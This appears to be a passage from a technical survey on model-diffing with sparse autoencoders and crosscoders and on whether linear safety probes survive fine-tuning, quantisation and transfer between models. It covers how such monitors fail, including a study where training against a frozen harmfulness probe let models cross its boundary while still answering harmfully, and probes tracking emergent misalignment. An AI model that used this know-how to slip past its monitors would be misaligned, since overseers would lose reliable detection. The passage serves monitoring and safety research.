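They compared the latents before and after this fine-tuning on 44 test questions and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most. They then added each latent's direction to the original model to see whether this produced malicious answers. Of the ten latents with the strongest effects, they named the most effective one "toxic persona". Subtracting it from the misaligned models could also suppress the behaviour. The change in its activity perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models.

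Wang and colleagues checked whether this latent meant the same thing in the base and post-trained models. In the base model, the pretraining passages that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. In the post-trained model, the chats that activated it most were mostly jailbreaks and text that users had flagged as offensive. It responded more strongly to jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona than to other jailbreaks, separating the two with an AUROC of 0.93. Steering with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The theme is similar across these results, which is good evidence of configural invariance. None of these checks compares the scale of the latent's scores between the base and post-trained models.

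Wang and colleagues' main comparison was between two post-trained models, one before and one after a short fine-tuning. Any constant error from using an autoencoder trained on the base model therefore largely cancels, so the comparison didn't need scales to be equal between the base and post-trained models. They point out that longer or broader training might change the representations too much for this method.

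The researchers also knew in advance which behaviour they were looking for. When they ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona latent came 58th. An auditor working through the list could still have found it, but probably more slowly.

### Two autoencoders trained on the same model

A researcher can train a separate autoencoder on each model and match their latents. If only 30% of the latents have a match, that alone doesn't show that post-training replaced the other 70%.

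Two autoencoders trained on the same model can differ just as much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A pair counted as shared if both methods chose it and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 30% of their latents in Llama 3.1 8B, where each had 131,000, and 42% in Pythia 160M, where each had about 33,000.

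The overlap between seeds depends heavily on the autoencoder. It was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. Autoencoders that penalise the total activity of the latents agreed more across seeds than *TopK* autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents. Each comparison of two models therefore needs its own baseline, not a universal 30%. For example, a researcher could train two autoencoders with different seeds on each model. If two base autoencoders share 32% of their latents and a base and a chat autoencoder share 30%, the comparison shows almost no effect of post-training. If the base and chat autoencoders share only 15%, post-training probably changed something.

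The base and chat autoencoders should also start from different seeds, because a shared seed could make them look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Google's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains some good matches others had found between layers.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports higher reproducibility. Across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The figure is higher partly because the model and dictionary were smaller, and the matching rule used only the decoder. Most latents appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable ones accounted for most of the reconstruction, while the unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

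The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. A latent may therefore lack a match only because the two autoencoders divided the same region differently. Unmatched latents for formatting are especially hard to interpret, because either a new chat format or a new seed could produce them.

Two latents with matching directions can still do different things, because they may be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested matched latents from different seeds in two vision models. Li removed the contribution of each latent in a pair separately and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first latent's effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending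 on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

Li also found a cheaper test that predicted the outcome well, based on what the two latents add at their own layer:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across many inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The same limit on the difference corresponds to an error of at most 0.25. If ρ is 0.8, even two latents with identical directions and equal strength have an error of 0.4, which is above the limit. The formula should also apply to language models, though Li tested only vision models.

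### How a crosscoder compares two models

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary on both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and Minder and colleagues describe the version used for base and chat models. For each token, it works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and take their activations, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer.
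2. Feed both activations to one encoder, which produces a single list of latent activations f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero.
3. Rebuild each model's activation from that one list, using a separate set of directions for each model.

In symbols, the two reconstructions are

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

Each latent therefore has one activation but two directions. If a concept matters in both models, both directions need some length. If it exists only in the chat model, the base direction has nothing to rebuild and should shrink to zero. The *relative norm difference* puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

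Δ = ½ × (1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|))

Δ is 0.5 when the base and chat directions have equal length, and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent *chat-only* if Δ is above 0.9, *shared* if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *base-only* if it is below 0.1.

An ordinary crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version produced 3,176 latents classified as chat-only, but most of them turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

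### How the training loss creates false chat-only latents

The ordinary crosscoder keeps its latents sparse by adding a penalty to the loss, known as an L1 penalty:

penalty = Σ f_j (|d_j,base| + |d_j,chat|)

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which it can make a shared concept look new.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a small but real base direction. Suppose a latent has activation 1 whenever its concept appears, and should add 1 unit in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model. For each model, training minimises

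(a − x)² + μx

where a is the correct amount, x is the learned amount and μ is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at x = a − μ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With μ = 0.6, the crosscoder learns 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Δ is then 1, so the latent counts as chat-only, although the correct amounts would give 0.875, below the cut-off.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents. A single shared latent with two directions of length 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty per unit of activation. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together give the same penalty and reconstruction, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, with identical directions in the two models. In a less obvious case, several other latents together reconstruct the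 concept in the base model.

To detect these errors, they developed *latent scaling*. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = argmin over β of Σ |β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)|²

The sum runs over many tokens x. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

β_base = Σ f(x) (d_chat · h_base(x)) / (|d_chat|² Σ f(x)²)

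They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the latent's contribution is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, ν would be 0.25 if nothing else in the activations correlated with the latent, while the decoder lengths suggest zero. The ratio resembles a comparison of loadings between two groups, because it compares how much each model's activation changes per unit of the latent.

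To distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation with two other targets in place of the activations. They fit the reconstruction errors to detect complete shrinkage, which leaves the missing contribution in the base model's error. Fitting the reconstructions detects latent decoupling, because other latents have already rebuilt the contribution there. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

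Training the crosscoder with *BatchTopK* avoids most of these problems. For a batch of n inputs, this method keeps only the nk strongest latent activations, where k is the average number allowed per input. It does not penalize the length of the crosscoder's directions, so nothing pushes a small base direction to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept between two latents, because that would use two of the limited activations instead of one. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most chat-only latents were truly chat-specific, and Δ correlated strongly with both ratios. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 models and in models trained with reinforcement learning.

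### Testing whether the chat-only latents matter

Minder and colleagues then tested whether Δ picks out latents that affect the chat model's behaviour. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them into a top and a bottom half. For each half S, they added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activation:

h_S = h_base + Σ over j in S of f_j d_j,chat

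As in their template-token experiment, the researchers measured how far the resulting predictions diverged from the unmodified chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents with the higher Δ reduced the divergence by 50% over the first nine tokens they scored, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the ordinary crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other half. When the researchers ranked those latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Both crosscoders had therefore captured useful differences between the models, but ranking by Δ did not identify the relevant latents in the ordinary one.

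Many of the BatchTopK latents also had clear themes. One activated strongly on "When were you scared?", which is about the model's own experience, and much less on "When are people scared?". Another activated on a remark disparaging French people but not at all on a question about building a bomb, so it doesn't detect everything the model might refuse.

The crosscoder's dictionary is far from complete. Over full replies, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it did. Post-training may therefore have changed a behaviour even if it has no chat-only latent.

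The prompt format also affects which latents look chat-only. If the base model was barely trained on the template, nearly anything the chat model computes at template tokens will look chat-only, and 40% of the chat-only latents are mainly active at those tokens. Repeating the comparison with plain speaker labels in place of the template would show which of these latents depend on the special tokens.

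Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly trained crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new contexts, because both models share a single activation f_j for each latent. Suppose the base model has a direction for danger that is active in news reports about bombings, and post-training makes the same direction active when a user asks for bomb-making instructions. On that request, the direction is active in the chat model but not in the base model. One shared activation can't fit both, so the crosscoder may add a latent with no base direction, even though the base model already had the concept. The refusal results of Galichin and colleagues suggest that such reuse happens. Comparing each chat-only direction with the dictionary of a base-model autoencoder would help find these cases.

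### Crosscoders that miss real differences

BatchTopK crosscoders can make the opposite mistake and miss concepts that only one model has. They must reconstruct both models' activations with a limited number of active latents, and a latent that helps with both usually reduces the total error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found with artificial data that crosscoders learn concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. To counter this, they reserve part of the dictionary for each model and fix the other model's direction at zero. This recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that the crosscoder labelled as exclusive. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm. The method is less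 suitable for estimating how much post-training changed.

Small changes are especially easy to miss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models with narrow fine-tuning, for instance on a false fact or a secret word. The fine-tuning strongly affected behaviour but changed the activations so little that existing crosscoders failed to find the relevant latents. Their version adds a term for the difference between the two models:

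extra loss = |(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_j,tuned − d_j,base)|²

Only latents outside a reserved shared group can contribute to the sum. The training data also includes replies written by each model, which makes the differences easier to detect. The method found latents that controlled the new behaviour in all ten models. Examining the activation differences directly, without a dictionary, worked about as well.

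The number of chat-only latents depends heavily on the training loss. An L1 penalty can create them, ordinary BatchTopK training can miss them, and reserving latents for the chat model guarantees some. A paper that reports this number should also report latent scaling ratios and, ideally, the result for two copies of the same model, where any latent exclusive to one copy must be an artefact.

### What different kinds of training change

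Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in two Qwen base models, each trained both ways on identical data. Most latents had directions of similar length before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised latents, while reinforcement learning changed fewer of them and did so more gradually. This fits the models' behaviour on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

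Their crosscoder used the L1-style penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of the specialised latents may be artefacts. The comparison between the two training methods is more robust than either count, but it could still be biased, because a method that changes the activations more could also cause more shrinkage and decoupling.

Another design keeps every direction fixed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on pooled activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics. They then applied the autoencoder unchanged to all 13 checkpoints and tracked each latent's average activation. Because there is only one dictionary, differences between seeds can't affect the comparison. But a new concept may be too rare in the pooled data to get its own latent.

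Only about ten latents changed substantially. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the end of the network. The latents that became more active mostly responded to arithmetic operators, the markers around formulas and the breaks between steps. Latents for the objects and units in the problems became less active.

The training had mainly taught the model to present its answers in the expected format. Adding the amplified latents' directions to the original model raised the share of correct answers in that format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, but 2,000 further training steps raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training can also improve reasoning. Before those further steps, a latent that responds to step breaks would have become more active without a comparable improvement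 in reasoning, and a researcher who had labelled it "careful reasoning" could easily have mistaken the new formatting for better reasoning.

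## Rechecking probes after fine-tuning and quantisation

A model often changes after someone has fitted a probe to it. A company may fine-tune the model on company records or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, while the monitoring software keeps using the probe's old direction and threshold. These changes are usually smaller than those that turn a base model into an assistant, but they happen more often, so collecting new labels each time becomes expensive.

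### How the updates change the weights

*Quantisation* rounds the weights to a small set of values. An 8-bit weight can take at most 256 values, and a 4-bit weight only 16. Developers design the rounding to change the model's outputs as little as possible.

Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) does this cheaply by freezing each original weight matrix W and training a small correction, which up to a constant factor gives

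W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together, B and A have about 131,000 entries, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The trained correction is called an adapter. Software can keep it separate while the model runs or *merge* it by adding BA to W once. *QLoRA* quantises W, typically to 4 bits, before training the adapter.

### Frozen probes after twelve updates

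Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Five were quantisation methods, and three were LoRA adapters trained to follow general instructions, to behave more safely, or to remove personal information from text. The other four were merged versions of those three adapters and a QLoRA adapter trained for safety.

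The probes covered four constructs at six layers and read the last token of a prompt in chat format. Duan fitted five probes per construct and layer, each on a different 85% of the training prompts. Each combination of model, construct, update, layer and probe is a cell. Three of the quantisation methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells. Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as an outright failure.

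| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Separate and merged adapters gave almost identical results, so the loss comes from the change in weights, not from how the software applies it. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning also held at cut-offs from 0.03 to 0.07, with quantisation below 7% and every kind of fine-tuning above 35%.

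Duan's claim that QLoRA is especially damaging rests on an uneven comparison with LoRA. The QLoRA adapter was trained only for safety, whereas the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training data. The published confidence intervals are also probably much too narrow, because they treat every cell as a separate observation when all the fine-tuning results come from eight separately trained adapters, four per model. In a partial check, Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

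The construct mattered about as much as the update.

| Construct | What the probe separates | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | prompts with and without personal details | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | harmful and harmless prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | matched synthetic prompts with high and low stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
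| Refusal-compliance | unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

These rates include the quantised models. Of the 360 big drops for personal information, at most 16 can come from quantisation, so fine-tuning caused a big drop in at least 82% of its cells. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow, surface-level property, and that the model may encode it along low-variance directions that fine-tuning can easily displace. Some of the adapters also changed how the model handles personal information.

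A fixed limit of 0.05 is stricter for weak probes than for strong ones. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe at 0.848 crosses the limit after losing about 19% of its gap-to-noise ratio, while one at 0.993 has to lose about 36%. The same conversion applied to the median changes gives losses of roughly 31% for personal information and 8% for refusal-compliance. Personal information still has the larger loss, but the contrast is less extreme than 57% against 8%.

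Duan also trained models to predict the loss from information available before an update, such as the layer, the construct and the geometry of the original activations. For a type of update absent from the training data, predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. On an unseen language model, the advantage was much smaller (0.67 against 0.64). Such predictions can help researchers decide which probes to retest first, but they can't replace retesting.

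### What a retrained probe recovers

In 42 cells, Duan fitted new probes to the updated model's activations. These recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. A linear probe could therefore still separate the classes after fine-tuning, but it needed a different boundary.

A retrained probe also adapts to the noise, so its direction can change even if the difference in means hasn't. A change in the probe's direction therefore doesn't show that the concept's direction has rotated. Duan acknowledges that the study doesn't explain which internal directions move. Comparing the difference in means before and after each update would help show whether the concept's direction moved.

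*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Training models to lower a frozen probe's harmfulness score moved their activations across the probe's boundary, but the models still gave harmful answers. Newly fitted probes could still detect the targeted property after probe-guided training.

### Realigning activations without labels

Retraining needs labelled examples, which the user of a probe may no longer have. Duan tested a repair that needs only unlabelled text:

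1. Collect prompts that are not in the test set. Nobody has to label them.
2. Run every prompt through both the old and the updated model, and save the two activations at the same layer and token.
3. Fit a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
4. For each later text, multiply the updated model's activation by A and apply the old probe.

As with the maps between unrelated models, the last step is equivalent to using a new probe direction, Aᵀw, which requires no labels. The same matrix works for every probe at a given layer.

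Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The frozen probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. That criterion is lenient, but the recoveries were much better than it required. For personal information, the frozen probes had lost 0.13–0.15 AUROC, and the best realigned ones reached 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. A random rotation, or a matrix fitted on mismatched pairs of activations, made the probes worse.

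The paper doesn't specify how to fit A, so Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tried two methods. *Ridge regression* allows any matrix but penalises large entries:

minimise Σ |A h_new − h_old|² + k|A|²

*Orthogonal Procrustes* drops the penalty and allows only rotations and reflections, so it preserves all lengths and angles.

The choice between Procrustes and ridge regression matters even if the update changed nothing. In that case, Procrustes correctly returns the identity matrix. Ridge regression instead multiplies each principal component of the activations by s/(s + k), where s is the component's variance in the alignment text and k is the ridge penalty, scaled to the sample size. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to two components with variances of 9 and 0.1, and k is 1. Ridge regression shrinks them to 0.9 and 0.09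 of their size, which rotates the effective probe by 39 degrees. A smaller k distorts the probe less, but the components that vary least in the alignment text always shrink the most.

Realignment therefore assumes that the alignment prompts vary enough along the probe's direction. For example, prompts without personal details may give a poor map for a personal-information probe. Realignment also requires the old model or its saved activations, and a linear map must describe the change well.

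Duan's perfect record may not hold for larger updates. Shire and Kim describe another study, which tested frozen probes across the post-training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the drop in probe performance came with supervised fine-tuning. Realignment recovered much of it, but sometimes performed worse than retraining the probe or even leaving it frozen.

### Good rankings with the wrong error rate

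Duan's failure marks depend on AUROC, so they can miss a shift in the scores. Shire and Kim tested for such shifts with probes for harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed through 16 public model updates. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria flagged none of the 18 tests, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them. In the worst case, from the base Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruct version, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's instruct model, the false-positive rate instead fell by about 95%. Recall also dropped from 74% to 37%, so a monitor would have missed most harmful prompts even though its AUROC stayed at 0.97.

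Eight of the ten increases came from the nine tests that started from a base model's activations on plain text. The other nine tests mostly compared post-trained models, using their chat templates. The starting model may explain the difference, but Shire and Kim caution that the input format also differed.

To see which invariance had failed, they replaced each new score distribution with the old one, shifted and stretched to match the new mean and standard deviation. This reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cells, including 17 of the 22 where the rate had changed substantially. A shift alone was not enough, so both the intercept and the spread had changed.

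Realignment often failed to correct the threshold. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with Procrustes in 13 of 27. Ridge regression probably did worse because its shrinkage narrows the spread of the scores. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better in the tests that started mostly from base models.

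The stored prompts can also show whether a reset is necessary. Shire and Kim ran them through the updated model and used the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores to estimate the false-positive rate at threshold T as

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

They then compared this estimate with the one from before the update. Across many layers, the check caught 92% of the cases where the true rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria, and it passed 90% of the other cases.

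### Describing a text by its distance from other texts

Another approach makes the probe's input less dependent on the model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose several hundred reference texts, called anchors, and describe every new text x by its angle to each anchor aⱼ:

rⱼ(x) = arccos( h(x) · h(aⱼ) / (|h(x)| |h(aⱼ)|) )

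With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. If two models' activations differed only by a rotation, the angles would be identical. A *local* version uses one layer, and a *global* version joins several layers into one long vector before computing the angles.

Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment on Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, using the same set of unsafe and safe-looking prompts, XSTest. They fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The table shows the average change in AUROC.

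| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Global anchors | Local anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, quantised | −0.036 to −0.023 | −0.003 | −0.026 to −0.023 |
| 7B, quantised | −0.003 to −0.002 | −0.001 to +0.001 | −0.004 to −0.002 |
| 3B, LoRA or QLoRA | −0.098 to −0.080 | −0.042 to −0.033 | −0.074 to −0.040 |
| 7B, LoRA or QLoRA | −0.081 to −0.048 | −0.012 to −0.001 | −0.130 to −0.065 |

Fine-tuning again damaged the probes more than quantisation did. But the ordinary probes were much less stable than in Duan's study, where the same kind of probe had a median loss of 0.005. Duan's median includes quantised models and adapters trained for other purposes, which explains part of the difference. QLoRA wasn't consistently worse than LoRA, so Duan's ranking of the two may reflect the choice of training data.

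The global version did best, but perhaps not because it uses angles. The local version, which also uses angles, lost less than the ordinary probe in all four fine-tuning settings on the 3B model but more in all four on the 7B model, so angles alone don't reliably protect a probe from fine-tuning. Much of the global version's advantage may come from combining six layers. Fitting an ordinary probe on the same six layers together would test this.

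The tests also reused the anchors' activations from the original model, comparing them with activations for new texts in the updated model. Bakker and Louizos expected that running the anchors through the updated model might help, because a shift shared by texts and anchors would cancel out. For the global version, this made little difference in some settings and worsened results in others.

### Carrying a probe to a different model

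Anchors can also carry probes between separately trained models if both models process the same anchor texts. The carried probes kept 85–99% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model, averaged within each type of task. Some clearly failed, however. A carried probe for whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.79, so the carried probe failed to detect information that was present in the model.

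*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) used Procrustes maps, fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences, to transfer probes between 30 ordered pairs of models from four families. Difference-in-means probes for prompt properties such as harmfulness kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance AUROC after transfer. Across four tasks, transfer with these maps beat transfer with global anchors by an average of 0.19 AUROC.

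More flexible maps, including ridge regression and neural networks, matched the anchor sentences more closely, but probes transferred with them worked less well. A low reconstruction error is therefore a poor reason to choose a map. Alpman and Altun attribute the worse transfer to uneven shrinkage, the same distortion as in the two-component example.

Transfer was weaker when the label described the model's own behaviour. AUROC for predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This was partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts, which no map between activations can fix.

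In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The training loss also penalised maps that failed to undo each other. A probe from Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M's mapped activations as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors for the reply's language transferred well between two Gemma 2 models for some languages and poorly for others. The maps were fitted on ordinary internet text, so the results don't cover chat templates.

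### Probes during pretraining

Pretraining changes a model far more than a small adapter does. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes at one checkpoint to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, then applied them to later checkpoints. Their best probe was a small transformer that receives activations from every layer. When trained on the OLMo-3 7B checkpoint at 200,000 steps, it had an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. A LoRA-based probe fell from 0.674 to 0.568. Linear probes reached only 0.581 on the checkpoint they were trained on, which is already close to chance (0.5), so their scores had little room to fall.

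Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and success is invariant. A simpler explanation is that hard questions stay hard, so a probe that measures difficulty would rank questions well at any checkpoint. Their stress test fits this explanation. When they damaged a checkpoint with random noise, AUROC hardly changed, even though the checkpoint's true average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29 and the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46.

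A frozen probe can perform as well as before and still do worse than a newly fitted one, as can also happen after post-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* fitted new truth probes at successive OLMo-3 7B checkpoints, and their error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model.

All these methods need labels once, to train the original probe. They differ in what they need after the model changes.

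| Method | New labels? | Same texts through both models? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained probe | yes | no |
| Realignment, Procrustes or stitching | no | yes |
| Anchors, different model | no | yes, the anchors |
| Anchors, updated model | no | no, if the old anchor activations are kept |
| Frozen probe at a later checkpoint | no | no |

Checking that any of them worked still takes some labelled examples from the new model's setting.

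### When the change in score is real

Realignment treats the old activations as correct, which is a problem if the model has changed. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used such changes as a warning sign. They fixed seven directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and tracked the average activation along them on 115 neutral prompts while fine-tuning four models. In the invariance model, a shift in this average is a change in the intercept w · τ.

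A monitor calibrated on earlier training runs used the seven drifts to identify checkpoints that gave misaligned answers. On new datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. A realignment map with an offset, fitted on the same neutral prompts, would have removed this signal by reducing the average drift to zero.

Harmless training can also cause a lot of drift, so drift alone doesn't prove that a model has become dangerous. Two Llama runs moved about equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Telling them apart required the full set of seven drifts. It is therefore worth saving the unaligned scores and testing the model's behaviour before repairing a probe.

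### Why the refusal-compliance probes were stable

Duan's refusal-compliance probes were stable, whereas a base model's refusal direction barely controls refusals in the instruct version. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two experiments differ in several ways.

Duan started from models that had already been trained as assistants. Heidari and colleagues found the same contrast for evaluation awareness, where directions were nearly identical across post-trained stages but clearly different in the base model. The updates also differed in size, because a rank-16 adapter is a much smaller change than a developer's whole post-training. But small updates can still do harm, as the losses after 256 examples show.

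The most important difference is probably what the probes measure. Duan's "refusal" labels separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, rather than recording whether the model refused, so the probe measures something closer to harmfulness. Tsatsos trained probes on the same prompt collection and found that they ranked harmful requests well even after the change from base to chat model. Duan also tested only whether the direction could be read, whereas the refusal experiments tested whether it controlled the model's answers.

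A direct comparison would involve labelling prompts by whether the instruct model actually refuses them, fitting a probe to those labels, and testing after each of Duan's updates whether the probe still predicts refusals and whether intervening with it still changes them.

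## A complete invariance test, worked through

This example uses an invented probe that detects harmful requests. A company fitted the probe on a chat model using plain text and now wants to use the same direction and threshold inside the chat template. The model, the layer and the token position (the last token of the user's request) stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the template tokens before the request.

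Its plain-text scores have the same distributions as the original condition in the earlier worked example. Both are normal with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. The threshold of 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 64%.

### Stating the claim

"The probe works in chats" could mean several things. If the company only wants to sort chats for human review, the probe has to rank harmful requests above harmless ones. If it also wants to keep the old threshold, the intercept, the gap and the noise have to stay the same in chats. If it wants to claim that the model relies on the direction, it needs to test that claim with an intervention.

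Suppose the company wants to keep the threshold. It handles 10,000 harmless requests a day, so a 5% false-positive rate means 500 false alarms. Its reviewers can check 800, so the false-positive rate can't exceed 8%. Customers write their own system messages, so the claim has to cover many wordings, and the researcher tests 12.

### Setting margins in advance

The researcher next decides how much each quantity may change. The last column shows what happens at the limits if nothing else changes.

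| Level | Quantity | Margin | Effect at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | AUROC of a fresh probe in each format | at least 0.85 | – |
| Metric | gap between the classes | ±0.2 | recall of 56% or 71% |
| Scalar | average score of harmless requests | ±0.2 | false-positive rate of 3% or 7% |
| Strict | standard deviation of each class | 0.9 to 1.1 times the old one | false-positive rate of 3% or 7% |

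If the harmless average rises by 0.2 and the standard deviation by 10%, both changes are within their margins, but the false-positive rate is 9%, above the 8% limit. The researcher therefore also tests the false-positive rate directly against that limit.

If the margins were set after seeing the scores, it would be easy to choose ones that the probe passes. Duan fixed the criteria for the model-update study before the full run, including a rule that only probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update would count. Without such a rule, probes that never worked would look stable because they had little accuracy to lose.

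### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of exactly zero. A p-value above 0.05 means they don't, which may only be because the sample is small. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a study in which two groups of 15 people differed in average mood by 0.32 points (p = 0.42). If the researchers care about differences of half a point or more, this result is inconclusive, because the 90% confidence interval, from −0.99 to 0.35, extends past −0.5.

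An *equivalence test* asks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. For an observed difference d, a margin m and a standard error SE, it computes

t_lower = (d + m) / SE

t_upper = (d − m) / SE

The two groups count as equivalent if t_lower is significantly above zero and t_upper is significantly below it. With one-sided tests at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margins. In the mood example, the same difference with 200 people per group gives an interval from −0.50 to −0.14, just inside the half-point margin (p = 0.048). The ordinary test is also significant (p = 0.003), so the groups do differ, but by too little to matter.

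Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017), in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, apply this to the usual sequence of invariance tests. They point out that a series of non-significant chi-squared tests never establishes invariance, and that a violation missed at one step carries over to the next. In their version, the researcher moves up a level only after showing that the misfit is smaller than a given tolerance, and otherwise stops at the last level that passed. They also recommend reporting the smallest tolerance at which the data would have passed, so that readers can apply their own standards.

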